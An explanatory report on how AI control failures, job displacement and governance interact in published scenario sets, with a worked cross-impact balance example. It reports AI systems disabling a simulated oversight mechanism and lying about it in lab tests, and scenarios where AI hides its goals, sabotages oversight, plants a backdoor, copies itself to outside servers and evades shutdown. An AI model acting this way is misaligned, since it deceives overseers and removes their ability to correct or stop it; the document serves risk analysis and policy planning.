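# How AI control failures, job displacement and governance affect one another in scenario analyses of AI risk

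## Loss of control, job displacement and governance as linked risks

Scenario analyses of artificial intelligence (AI) describe possible futures and what each would require of governments. Many share three concerns: AI systems may escape human control, AI may take over paid work now done by people, and public institutions may respond too slowly or too weakly to either. Analysts who assess these concerns separately miss how they affect one another. Each can make the others worse, and sometimes one limits another. For instance, a company that cannot trust an AI system has less reason to replace its staff with it.

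### What the three terms mean

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives a commonly used definition of loss of control. It covers cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task, as chatbots can) "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". For example, an AI system might copy itself onto rented computers in several countries and make new copies as fast as its operators delete the old ones. Regaining control would be extremely costly if the only remaining way to stop the system were to cut networks on which hospitals and banks also depend, and impossible if even that would fail.

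Loss of control over AI was still hypothetical when Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026. Some experts think it implausible, while others consider human extinction a possible result. An AI system would have to be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability, and people would have to have deployed it with enough access and permissions to do harm. This last condition is as much a business decision as a technical one, because an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) needs access to the accounts to do a bookkeeper's job.

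A control failure is any event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, from a minor breach up to loss of control. An agent that deletes emails its user wanted to keep is a minor example. Bengio and colleagues describe a more troubling one from laboratory tests, in which researchers told AI models to reach a goal "at all costs" and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then gave false accounts of what they had done. This fell far short of loss of control because the researchers could end the test at any time.

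Job displacement happens when AI takes over paid work and people lose jobs, hours or wages, or never get hired. One study in the same review found that within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online freelance platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. Exposure is broader than displacement because it covers every job with tasks that AI can do or help with, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies by one estimate. Exposed workers may keep their jobs or even gain, for example if AI makes a product cheaper and customers buy so much more of it that the employer still needs as many people.

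A governance requirement is what public institutions would have to be able to do in a given scenario to keep harm within acceptable limits, and the risk is that they cannot do it. Where AI displaces workers in a few trades, a state might need unemployment insurance and retraining that reach those workers, although studies of retraining show mixed results. For scenarios where many AI systems interact too fast for people to step in, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a preprint on responding after control is lost, proposes circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance, modelled on the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. For more severe events, it also proposes regulators with the power to order emergency shutdowns. Timing is part of the requirement too, since the best AI systems improve from month to month while a major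 law usually takes years to draft and pass.

### Scenarios, forecasts and risk estimates

A forecast gives a number or probability for an outcome by a certain date, and it later turns out to be right or wrong. For example, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. A risk estimate combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. An insurer who estimates a 1% yearly chance of a £10 million fire expects an average loss of £100,000 a year.

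A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future that planners use to test plans, without any claim about how likely that future is. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for policymakers, omits probabilities on the reasoning that under deep uncertainty nobody knows even the range of outcomes and more data will not settle the odds. This approach is useful for loss of control, which could be extremely severe but whose probability is so disputed among experts that few would trust a risk estimate made by multiplying the two. Planners can still ask whether the country's emergency powers would work if it happened.

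Scenario writers choose what happens, so a story in which unemployment soars and AI systems slip out of control in the same year is no evidence that either caused the other. The UK scenarios also deliberately leave out any policy intervention by the UK government so that departments can try out their own. The worst outcomes in these scenarios therefore occur without a UK government response. To understand how the three risks affect one another, readers need to check whether each claim was assumed by a writer, calculated by a model from assumptions, or observed.

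### Five links

Five causal links, each running from a cause to an effect, connect control, jobs and governance.

Control failures cause economic loss, both through the AI system's actions and through efforts to contain it. Containment means stopping an AI system that is already acting outside control, and it can involve cutting off data centres, networks or electricity. Gruetzemacher warns that the loss of digital infrastructure alone could set off a supply-chain catastrophe.

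Making AI systems more reliable can speed up job displacement. An employer gains little from handing a whole job to a system that makes frequent mistakes, because somebody still has to check the work. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged even the leading agents unreliable enough to hamper their deployment in many settings, an obstacle that better engineering removes.

Incidents change regulation, though how much is uncertain. In one of the UK scenarios, dangerous incidents lead to more safety research and cooperation between governments. In another, set during an arms race, people dismiss the warning signs and the AI system keeps control of critical infrastructure. Both responses are plausible, and regulators cannot tell from the scenarios which to expect.

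Automating work weakens oversight. People who stop doing a task lose practice at it and become less able to notice when a machine has done it badly. One clinical study found that, three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. People also defer to machines out of convenience. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort.

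Job displacement affects state capacity, a government's ability to raise money, make decisions and enforce them. When fewer people earn wages, wage taxes bring in less, and people who lose their jobs may need benefits. The effect on the budget depends largely on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, and on whether the state can tax the capital income that grows in its place. Displacement may also cause political strain that tax figures would not capture. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, warned in 2026 of "civil unrest" unless governments and companies soften the effect on jobs, Computer Weekly reported, though this is one banker's opinion.

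Some researchers take this last link much further, to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. Gruetzemacher counts this as a form of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues set such "passive" cases apart and concentrate on "active" ones, in which AI systems themselves undermine control. The link from displacement to loss of control is partly true by definition if enough dependence on AI counts as loss of control, but it needs evidence under the narrower definition.

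### Reinforcing and balancing loops

Links can form a loop, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to further change in the same direction. Penn State's course page *1.6 Types of Feedbacks and Their Effects* uses the example of a bank account, where interest raises the balance and the higher balance earns more interest. This is also called positive feedback, but "positive" refers to the direction of the change, not its merit, so the term also applies to the growth of unpaid debt.

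In a balancing loop, a change has effects that counteract it. Donella Meadows's *Thinking in Systems* (2015) gives the example of a cooling cup of coffee. The hotter the coffee is compared with the room, the faster it loses heat. This narrows the temperature gap, so the cooling slows until the two temperatures are equal.

AI risks can involve both reinforcing and balancing feedback loops. In a reinforcing loop, an office gives its drafting to an AI system, its staff get less practice and rely on the system more, and the office then hands over more work. In a balancing loop, regulators or firms respond to a serious failure by restricting what AI systems may do, and the restricted systems then fail less often or less badly.

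It can be hard to tell whether a longer feedback loop is reinforcing or balancing. For example, displacement might cut tax revenue, leaving the state with fewer inspectors. AI systems might then fail more often, and firms might lose trust in them and keep more workers. Every step but the last is harmful, yet the loop is balancing because displacement ends up limiting further displacement. The last step happens only if the firms themselves suffer from the failures. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to prevent them. In that case the loop doesn't close, and employers keep automating while the state gets poorer and failures multiply.

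### When two risks rise together

If job displacement and control failures both increase over five years, a third factor may be causing both increases, with neither affecting the other. Hot weather, for example, increases both sales of electric fans and cases of heatstroke, so banning fans would not reduce heatstroke.

Fast growth in AI capability could increase both job displacement and the risk of losing control. A more capable system can do more of the work people are paid to do, and it may also be better at evading oversight. In its scenarios, the Government Office for Science expects technical safety and governance measures to lag behind capability, perhaps by more when capability grows faster. It also generally assumes that higher capability leads to wider adoption, but acknowledges that legal or cultural barriers could keep adoption, and therefore displacement, low even where capability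 is high.

Competition between developers could also make both control failures and job displacement more likely. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, so it has a reason to test less. The same competition produces cheaper and more capable systems, which give employers a stronger incentive to replace staff.

The right policy depends on which explanation is true. If job displacement causes control failures, perhaps because firms dismissed the people who checked AI systems' output, a rule that keeps qualified people in those jobs would reduce the failures. If capability growth causes both, the same rule would save some jobs but leave the systems about as hard to control, so a government would have to regulate the pace of development or testing before release. If competition is the cause, a company that holds back mostly loses business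 to the others, so a rule has to bind all the serious competitors, some of which are abroad.

To separate these explanations, researchers need comparisons in which the suspected common cause stays fixed, such as between two hospitals that use the same AI model but only one of which has kept its experienced readers of scans. The study of tumour detection helps because it measured what clinicians could do without AI, so better AI cannot in itself account for the drop. It does not show whether weaker skills lead to more control failures. Scenario sets cannot show this either, though one future in the UK set combines mass displacement with largely safe systems, so that set does not treat the two risks as inseparable. Both explanations could also be true, with capability growth increasing both risks and displacement further contributing to control failures.

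### Why analysts kept the risks apart

Analysts long assessed loss of control, job displacement and governance separately, partly for the good reason that the evidence differs. Economists study displacement through employment records, wages and hiring, and computer scientists study control largely by testing AI systems in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues accordingly classify loss of control as a malfunction and job effects as a systemic risk, and discuss institutional weaknesses in a chapter on risk management. They also note that some risks span more than one category.

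Treating the risks separately can also prevent confusion. In its first set of scenarios, developed in 2023, the Government Office for Science treated job displacement as one aspect of AI adoption. The 2026 set treats it as a separate uncertainty, because how widely people use AI and how it affects their jobs are different questions. But a finding that links two risks doesn't fit neatly into separate categories. The finding about clinicians' skills bears on both how people's work changes and whether they can still catch an AI system's mistakes, yet the *International AI Safety Report* puts it in a section on human autonomy, not under jobs or loss of control.

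## How scenario sets combine the three risks

Building a scenario set involves deciding which factors may vary, which combinations of them make sense, and which few combinations deserve a full story. Each decision affects whether control failures, job displacement and weak governance appear together, and whether one seems to cause another. The UK's *AI Scenarios 2030* is a good set to examine because the Government Office for Science has published its method, its scores and many of its causal assumptions.

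### Six critical uncertainties

A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose course nobody knows. The Government Office for Science uses six:

- Capability: how far AI improves by 2030, and in which kinds of work it matches or beats people.
- Distribution and model access: how many companies and countries can build leading AI systems, and how easily everyone else can use them.
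- Security: whether AI systems act as intended and stay under control, and how much harm malicious people do with them.
- Adoption: how widely people and organisations use AI, and how much they let it do on its own.
- Labour displacement: whether AI mainly helps workers or mainly replaces them.
- Global cooperation: whether countries agree on standards for AI, or compete and fight over it.

Each has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the most extreme outcomes that the office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 never means "none". AI systems are much better than those of 2026 even when capability is at 1, and some criminals still misuse them even when security is at 5.

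The security scale mixes two problems. A future gets a low score if AI systems evade human control, but also if they behave well and terrorists use them to do great harm. Readers therefore need the scenario's story as well as its score to tell how it treats loss of control.

None of the six is a measure of governance. Global cooperation comes closest, but it also covers war and the supply of computer chips. It concerns relations between countries, so a country with excellent inspectors and a well-funded welfare system would score the same as one with neither.

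### From 32 combinations to five

The method dates from the first edition of the scenarios, which the Government Office for Science developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. That edition had five uncertainties, because it still counted job displacement as part of adoption. The office described two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, such as very safe and very unsafe AI. This made 32 possible combinations, far too many for officials to read about.

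The office shortened the list using morphological analysis, which means writing out every combination and removing those that contradict themselves. Analysts take two outcomes at a time and ask whether both could be true in the same future, rather than judging each combination as a whole. Five scales form ten pairs, and each pair has four possible pairings of outcomes, so analysts have 40 questions to answer.

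If the experts had decided that businesses would never widely adopt dangerous AI, that judgement alone would have eliminated eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three scales can vary in eight ways. It would also have ruled out any future in which people hand important work to an AI system whose dangers they have not noticed.

The office's checks left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. Likelihood was not a criterion, so they could choose an unusual scenario that officials could learn from over a more probable one that resembled the others.

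After feedback from reviewers, the office gave displacement its own scale in the 2026 edition. A single scale would have hidden a difference between two of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth and Take-Off. Both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for displacement because firms use AI to produce more with roughly the same staff, while Take-Off scores 5 because firms use it to do without staff.

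A sixth scale also doubles the number of combinations to 64. The Government Office for Science states that it used the same method as before. Its account of the update describes new research, workshops, peer review and completely rewritten stories, but does not mention another round of eliminating combinations or another vote. Four of the five scenarios developed from 2023 scenarios, and the office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities. So it seems nobody systematically checked which levels of displacement fit with which levels of security.

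The office made some such checks by hand. For example, it raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the mass unemployment scenario because AI could hardly displace so many workers unless many firms used it.

### The five scenarios and their scores

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
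| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 and employers give AI systems little freedom, partly because of legal liability and public opposition. Job losses are mostly limited to junior staff in a few trades. Agents sometimes delete the wrong documents, but this does little harm.

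Progress is just as slow in Open Frontier, but AI systems that anybody can download and modify are now much closer in ability to the best private ones. Businesses adapt these open systems cheaply and lay off junior staff and some middle managers. People also remove the safeguards. Operators occasionally lose control altogether, and rogue systems gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages.

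In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks because of custom, law and a shortage of computing power. Unemployment holds steady and real wages grow, although many workers lose skills and struggle when the AI fails.

The Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios both include mass job displacement. The AI systems are mostly safe in Transformation Economy but secretly work against their operators in Take-Off.

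### Why the scores are not evidence of a causal link

In the table, high displacement tends to go with low security. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line pattern, from −1 (one falls along a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line pattern) to +1 (both rise along a straight line).

The correlation depends on how far each scenario's scores are above or below the averages, which are 3.2 for security and 3 for displacement. Slow Burn is 0.8 above the security average and 2 below the displacement average, and multiplying these differences gives −1.6. The products for the five scenarios add up to −7. The squared differences total 10.8 for security and 10 for displacement, and dividing −7 by the square root of 10.8 × 10 gives about −0.67.

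The correlation of −0.67 reflects which five scenarios the office wrote, not observed outcomes. Experts had picked the predecessors of these scenarios to be unlike one another. Five pairs of random numbers would also show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, roughly one time in five.

Most of this correlation comes from one editorial decision. The scenario that became Take-Off scored 4 for safety in the first edition. The Government Office for Science lowered the score to 1 when it merged the scenario with another about unpredictable AI. With the old score, the correlation would be −0.14, close to zero.

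The set also has no scenario that combines very low security with very low displacement, though it is easy to imagine a future in which AI systems fail often and publicly, so employers keep their staff. Adding one scenario that scores 1 on both scales would weaken the correlation from −0.67 to −0.24.

The office's own reasoning would lead a reader to expect that missing future. In an annex on how the uncertainties affect one another, the office argues that employers give secure AI systems more freedom and less supervision, which increases displacement, while less secure systems need more human supervision and so displace fewer people. By this reasoning, security and displacement should rise together, but in the scores, higher security tends to go with lower displacement.

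Comparing scenarios with equal capability doesn't establish a causal link between displacement and control failures either. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and Open Frontier is less secure and has more displacement. But its freely available models could explain both differences, because they make it cheap for a firm to automate office work and easy for a criminal to remove safeguards. If open distribution is the common cause, reducing layoffs would do nothing to stop the rogue systems.

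The annex is more useful than the correlation for studying causes because it describes, for each pair of uncertainties, which way the office thinks each one pushes the other. For example, weak cooperation between countries tends to lower security, though low security could also push countries to cooperate. It doesn't include the strength of these effects, which an analyst would have to add to use cross-impact balance, a method of scoring such effects to find combinations that are internally consistent.

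### Mass displacement with safe AI

The stories contain causal claims that can't be expressed as scores. In Transformation Economy, for example, the Government Office for Science describes safe AI that does great economic damage.

From 2029, AI systems can do most of the work of a person with a remote job. They make so few mistakes that employers trust them, and they cost far less than a worker. New companies built around AI disrupt older ones, which encourages other firms to accept the legal risks of adopting AI. Most firms automate many of their remote jobs. Only half of the people they replace find new work, often for less money.

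The damage then spreads beyond those workers. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and people who have lost jobs or wages spend less, which cancels almost all of the growth that AI was expected to bring. Two American companies supply nearly the whole market for leading AI systems, so much of the profit leaves the UK. The government collects less tax on wages just as it has to spend more on welfare.

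All this happens even though the AI systems generally do what their operators intend. Their reliability makes the displacement possible, as the annex predicts. A government that treated safe AI as a complete solution would be unprepared for this future.

Transformation Economy also includes gradual disempowerment without a control failure in the narrow sense. People still approve the most important decisions, and the systems would obey if they said no, but people overrule the AI less and less often. The office expects people to become increasingly disempowered as they leave more key decisions to AI, even if the systems remain secure.

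Firms have also nearly stopped hiring beginners in many trades, while experienced staff continue to leave the profession. The office treats this as a labour shortage. It could also be a safety problem, because today's junior accountants would be the ones checking an AI system's accounts in ten years. The story doesn't explore that possibility.

### Mass displacement with AI that deceives its operators

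Take-Off begins with a race between the United States, which has the most advanced AI systems, and China, which is close behind. Each fears permanent military disadvantage. AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. Developers neglect safety, and governments and firms rush to deploy the systems.

The leading system picked up its own goals during training, including resisting human control, and its developers did not notice. It hides these goals well, so problems look isolated and repairs seem to work. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss such concerns under the pressure of the race. By 2030 the system controls critical systems and quietly sabotages work that could limit its freedom.

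The same race and capable systems push unemployment above recession levels, so the link between the two risks comes largely from a common cause. But the Government Office for Science adds a direct link from displacement to control failure. In its scenario, AI does nearly all the thinking work, and most people can no longer contribute much to it. Those who still sign off decisions almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand, which makes it easier for the systems to pursue their hidden goals.

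The argument that insecure AI will displace fewer workers applies only while the AI's failures are visible, because employers respond to the mistakes they can see. Take-Off is therefore compatible with the argument, even though it has the worst security score and the most displacement. In that scenario, ordinary errors are exceptionally rare and the system conceals its real aims, so a firm has no more reason to hold back than if the system were safe.

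The two scenarios also differ on what mass unemployment does to the economy. In Transformation Economy, lost wages reduce spending and growth. In Take-Off, the economy booms even though millions are out of work, because the rich buy luxuries and companies invest heavily. Government revenue therefore depends not only on how many people lose their jobs, but also on who earns the profits, where they live, and whether the state can tax them.

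### Governance as an unanswered need

The Government Office for Science leaves UK policy out of all five scenarios. In those with high adoption and displacement, it also assumes that no new regulation, large redistribution programme such as a universal basic income, or public backlash has stopped the change.

The stories therefore show what government would need to do, but none describes what happens when government acts. In Transformation Economy, the state would have to support many unemployed people as its tax revenue from wages falls. In Open Frontier, Western regulators would need some influence over Chinese AI systems, on which their rules have little effect. In Take-Off, somebody would have to detect a deception that the developers have missed.

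A real government short of money would react, and its reaction would change what came next. It might dismiss inspectors, or it might tax AI companies and pay firms to keep their staff, which could slow displacement. Transformation Economy stops at the budget problem without covering the government's response, so it gives no reason to believe either way about whether displacement weakens a state's oversight of AI.

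Other governments still act in several of the scenarios. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries set shared safety standards after dangerous incidents. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so this scenario presumably includes some UK policy. Augmented Growth also has the best security score of the five scenarios. Anyone comparing it with Take-Off is partly comparing a world where governments responded with one where they didn't.

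Departments have to add governance outcomes to the scenarios themselves. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high capability and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It changed the meaning of security from how AI systems behave to whether governance can manage the risks without making the country less competitive, so governance can succeed or fail in its version. The department's published list of adapted uncertainties does not include displacement, although the department did study the effects on the health and care workforce.

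### Scenarios in which governments respond

*The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. Governments act and react throughout the scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis to build its scenarios. It narrowed 25 factors to nine, chosen to be as independent of each other as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether anybody knows a dependable way to make very advanced AI share its developers' goals (known as alignment). A third is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful AI.

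Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers, and ruling out one combination of answers to two of the questions removes 128 of those sets. Some exclusions were almost purely logical. For example, the leading American developer can't be a full year ahead of every competitor and also less than a year ahead of China. Other exclusions depended on judgement. The centre ruled out an all-out US-China race in futures where AI can't yet speed up AI research, because it thought governments would not see enough at stake. But governments can also race because they expect a breakthrough, even if it never happens.

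The centre also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It explained that such futures were less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. A scenario set may therefore omit a combination that its writers find believable.

The same process concentrated control failures in the scenarios with faster AI progress. The centre gave little attention to unsolved alignment in scenarios without automated AI research, because less capable systems would do less damage. In its two slower scenarios, Plateau and Big AI, the worst harm comes from hackers and from companies with too much power. In the UK's Open Frontier scenario, however, rogue systems evade shutdown even though progress is slow. Officials who used only the centre's scenarios might conclude that they would not face this problem if progress were slower.

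Job loss was one of the factors that the Centre for Future Generations dropped. It had defined job loss as an AI-caused rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points, and decided that this mostly followed from how independently AI systems can work. The UK office instead gave displacement its own scale. If a scenario set treats displacement only as a result, displacement cannot vary separately from capability, and analysts will not ask what it might cause in turn.

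Displacement nevertheless returned when the centre wrote the stories, as did several kinds of government response.

| Scenario | Control of AI systems | Jobs | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI remains limited; in one ending, hackers exploit freely available models | Most people have time to adapt in the calmer ending | After the attacks, the US, EU and China ban open publication of the largest models |
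| Big AI | Agents still need people to oversee them | Many office workers struggle as AI takes over tasks | Some test job guarantees in one ending; in the other, AI firms pressure the EU to weaken its rules |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent copies itself and escapes its developer's control | Automation shows up in national economic figures by 2029 | They fund safety research together and restrict new releases |
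| Arms race | Military urgency pushes safety aside | Junior programming jobs disappear first | The US rejects a pause because it could not verify China's compliance |
| Take-off | Researchers suspect that AI systems only pretend to share their developers' goals | By 2028 AI can fully automate many desk jobs | They back their leading AI companies and later start retraining programmes |

*Diplomacy* connects all three risks most closely. In the story, an AI agent called Nova secretly builds a backdoor into its developer's computers. Months later, a user presses it to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova uses the backdoor, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams. The developer, the US military's cyber command and cloud companies shut down the copies, which have made about $140,000 by then.

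That is a small sum, but the political effect is enormous. Governments hold an emergency summit and pay for joint safety research, and the US and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models. Fear of losing jobs adds to public pressure for stronger oversight. In one ending, dozens of countries sign a treaty that requires developers of the most advanced AI to get a licence, accept inspections and pay a 25% tax, which the member countries share. In the other, trust breaks down, alignment research falls behind, and both powers begin to loosen the ban.

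In the first ending, a control failure leads to rules that make further failures less likely, which is a balancing loop. But a treaty to keep AI under control does not by itself protect jobs. Unemployment still rises in places with weak labour protection, and governments eventually turn from retraining to large-scale redistribution because retraining can't keep up.

The Centre for Future Generations lists a crisis that sparks cooperation as one of the scenario's starting assumptions, so none of this is evidence that an incident would lead to a treaty. In the UK's Take-Off, people dismiss a similar warning, a leaked memo about an AI system trying to copy itself to an outside server. The responses might differ because Nova's escape has victims, journalists investigate it, and the developer admits it, while the system in Take-Off conceals its actions and a race gives everybody a reason not to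 look. An earlier event in Diplomacy fits this explanation. A year before Nova's escape, a company publishes research showing that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server, which alarms technical experts but gets little attention from policymakers.

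## Formal methods for modelling feedback between risks

Formal methods require analysts to state how strongly or how quickly one risk affects another, using scores, probabilities or delays. Other people can then check what follows from these estimates. The numbers are often still guesses, but the analysis can show which guesses most affect the result.

### How cross-impact balance works

Cross-impact balance finds combinations of outcomes that support one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published the method in 2006, and energy and climate researchers often build scenarios with it. It is stricter than morphological analysis, which only removes combinations that contradict themselves. For example, a restaurant can be cheap, excellent and empty without contradiction, so morphological analysis would keep that combination. Cross-impact balance would reject it because the low prices and good food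 would soon fill the restaurant.

Analysts begin with a list of factors and a few possible outcomes for each. For every pair of factors, they score how far each outcome of one promotes or hinders each outcome of the other. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses scores from −3 to +3. Each pair needs scores in both directions, because governance may affect jobs differently from how jobs affect governance, and these two-way scores let the method represent feedback.

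To test a combination, analysts take one factor at a time and add up the scores that each of its possible outcomes receives from the other factors. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, writes the sum for outcome $l$ of factor $j$ as

$$\theta_{j,l}(z) = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{i \to j}(z_i, l)$$

Here $z$ is the combination, $z_i$ is its outcome for factor $i$, and $C$ is the score that $z_i$ gives to outcome $l$. The combination is consistent if no factor has another outcome with a higher sum than its outcome in $z$.

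Cross-impact analysis, an older technique than cross-impact balance, goes back to experiments that Gordon and Hayward published in 1968, which *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) cites. Experts estimate how likely events are, taking into account the effects of other events that might occur. Cross-impact balance, by contrast, uses no probabilities, so a consistent combination may still be unlikely.

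### An invented example

The following scores are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of real effects. Each of the three factors has two possible outcomes: operators keep control of AI systems or their control is failing, job displacement is limited or wide, and governance is strong or weak.

| Influence from | on control kept | on displacement limited | on governance strong |
|---|---|---|---|
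| Control kept | – | −1 | 0 |
| Control failing | – | +1 | +2 |
| Displacement limited | +1 | – | +1 |
| Displacement wide | −1 | – | −1 |
| Governance strong | +2 | +2 | – |
| Governance weak | −2 | −2 | – |

The table lists scores only for the first outcome of each pair. The second outcome gets the same number with the opposite sign, so strong governance gives +2 to control being kept and −2 to control failing. A positive sum favours the first outcome, a negative sum favours the second, and zero allows either.

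Each score represents a causal claim. Control failure gives +2 to strong governance because, in this invented world, incidents prompt governments to act. Successful control gives −1 to limited displacement because employers hand more work to systems they trust.

One combination is control kept, displacement limited and governance strong. Kept control receives +1 from limited displacement and +2 from strong governance, for a total of +3. Limited displacement receives −1 from kept control and +2 from strong governance, for a total of +1. Strong governance receives +1 from limited displacement and 0 from kept control, for a total of +1. All three totals are positive, so the combination supports itself.

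The other seven combinations all fail:

| Control, displacement, governance | Sum for control kept | Sum for displacement limited | Sum for governance strong | Factors that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, limited, strong | +3 | +1 | +1 | None |
| Kept, limited, weak | −1 | −3 | +1 | All three |
| Kept, wide, strong | +1 | +1 | −1 | Displacement, governance |
| Kept, wide, weak | −3 | −3 | −1 | Control |
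| Failing, limited, strong | +3 | +3 | +3 | Control |
| Failing, limited, weak | −1 | −1 | +3 | Displacement, governance |
| Failing, wide, strong | +1 | +3 | +1 | Control, displacement |
| Failing, wide, weak | −3 | −1 | +1 | Governance |

The last row is the worst future, and it narrowly fails the test. Weak governance and wide displacement keep control failing, and weak governance keeps displacement wide. But control failures also push the government to act. Their +2 for strong governance outweighs the −1 from wide displacement, so weak governance cannot last.

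If people instead ignore incidents, failing control gives 0 to strong governance. The sum for strong governance in the last row then falls from +1 to −1, so weak governance passes and the worst future now supports itself too. The best future still passes, because control isn't failing in that future and the changed score doesn't apply. The world could therefore settle into either future with the same scores.

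A score of +1 would produce a tie, which also allows the worst future. The conclusion therefore depends on whether governments respond to incidents strongly (+2) or moderately (+1), a difference that experts might struggle to judge.

### Which scores rule out safe AI with mass displacement

The two combinations in which control is kept and displacement is wide both fail, although the UK's Transformation Economy scenario describes a very similar future. These results come from a few scores that another analyst could reasonably change, so the table does not establish that safe AI and mass job loss cannot last together.

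If governance is strong, two sums have to change. The sum for limited displacement, currently +1, has to fall by at least one point, and the sum for strong governance, currently −1, has to rise by at least one point. Lowering strong governance's effect on limited displacement from +2 to +1 would achieve the first change, and raising wide displacement's effect on strong governance from −1 to 0 would achieve the second. Together, these changes describe a government that regulates AI safety strictly, does less to protect jobs, and finds enough other money to keep its inspectors when revenue from wage taxes falls.

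Both changes produce ties, so the future with limited displacement also remains possible. If strong governance protected jobs even less, with a score of 0, wide displacement would score higher than limited displacement, and the future with limited displacement would no longer be possible.

If governance is weak, only control fails, but its sum is −3. One way to close the gap is to set the effects of wide displacement (−1) and weak governance (−2) on control to 0. This would make sense if control depended on engineering inside AI companies, with little help from regulators or people who had lost their jobs. Whether that is realistic is an empirical question.

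### Paths, uncertain scores and missing causes

Analysts can also start from an inconsistent combination and switch each factor to the outcome with the higher sum, repeating this until nothing changes. If they start from the worst future with the original scores, governance switches to strong first. Strong governance then restores control and limits displacement, and the process stops at the best future, as it does from all eight starting points.

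The result can depend on the order in which analysts switch the factors. With the score for ignored incidents, a scenario that starts with failing control, wide displacement and strong governance never settles if analysts switch all the factors at once. It alternates forever between that combination and the opposite outcome on every factor. Ross switches one factor at a time, beginning with the one furthest from its best-supported outcome, and the same starting point then leads to the best future. The endless cycle is therefore weak evidence of how a real society would behave.

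Ross warns that these simulated paths are structured expert judgement projected forward in steps, and that nobody has validated them against data as economists would validate a model. If 70% of the paths reach the same outcome, that doesn't mean the outcome has a 70% probability. Ross and Ross add that a combination can pass the test and still not make a coherent story.

Uncertainty about the scores is easier to handle. Ross and Ross give each score a confidence level, draw random values around the score, and count how often a combination still passes. At their lowest confidence level, the values have a standard deviation of 1.5. If draws for the invented +2 for governments' response to incidents followed a bell curve with that spread, about one in four would be +1 or lower, which is low enough for the worst future to sustain itself. At the highest confidence level, with a standard deviation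 of 0.2, fewer than one draw in a million would be that low.

The sums leave out effects that need two causes at once. For example, incidents might lead to stricter rules only where the state still has enough inspectors to write and enforce them. In the invented table, failing control adds the same +2 to strong governance whether displacement is limited or wide. Analysts could add a factor for inspectors, but they would then have to score it against every other factor.

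The scoring work grows quickly as factors are added. In a study of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross used 15 factors with three outcomes each, which required 1,890 scores and allowed more than 14 million combinations. To save time, they had a single AI model play a panel of five experts who debated each score. A study of AI risk that did the same would have an AI system judge how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this is circular because the tool making the estimates has the same kind of design as the systems being assessed.

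### An expert survey from 2022

A limited search of preprints found no study that applies cross-impact balance to AI risk. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes applying the method to interacting global systems more generally. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, recommends the older cross-impact analysis to AI developers for especially important decisions. It mentions one study of AI futures as an example, apparently a survey by Kyle Kilian and two colleagues.

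In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as how fast AI improves and how countries compete. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, which made 15,116,544 combinations. They asked AI specialists, risk analysts and others to rate each condition, and received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Respondents gave the highest impact rating to a very fast jump in AI capability, at 88 out of 100, followed by an arms race at 86 and AI systems that seek influence at 84.

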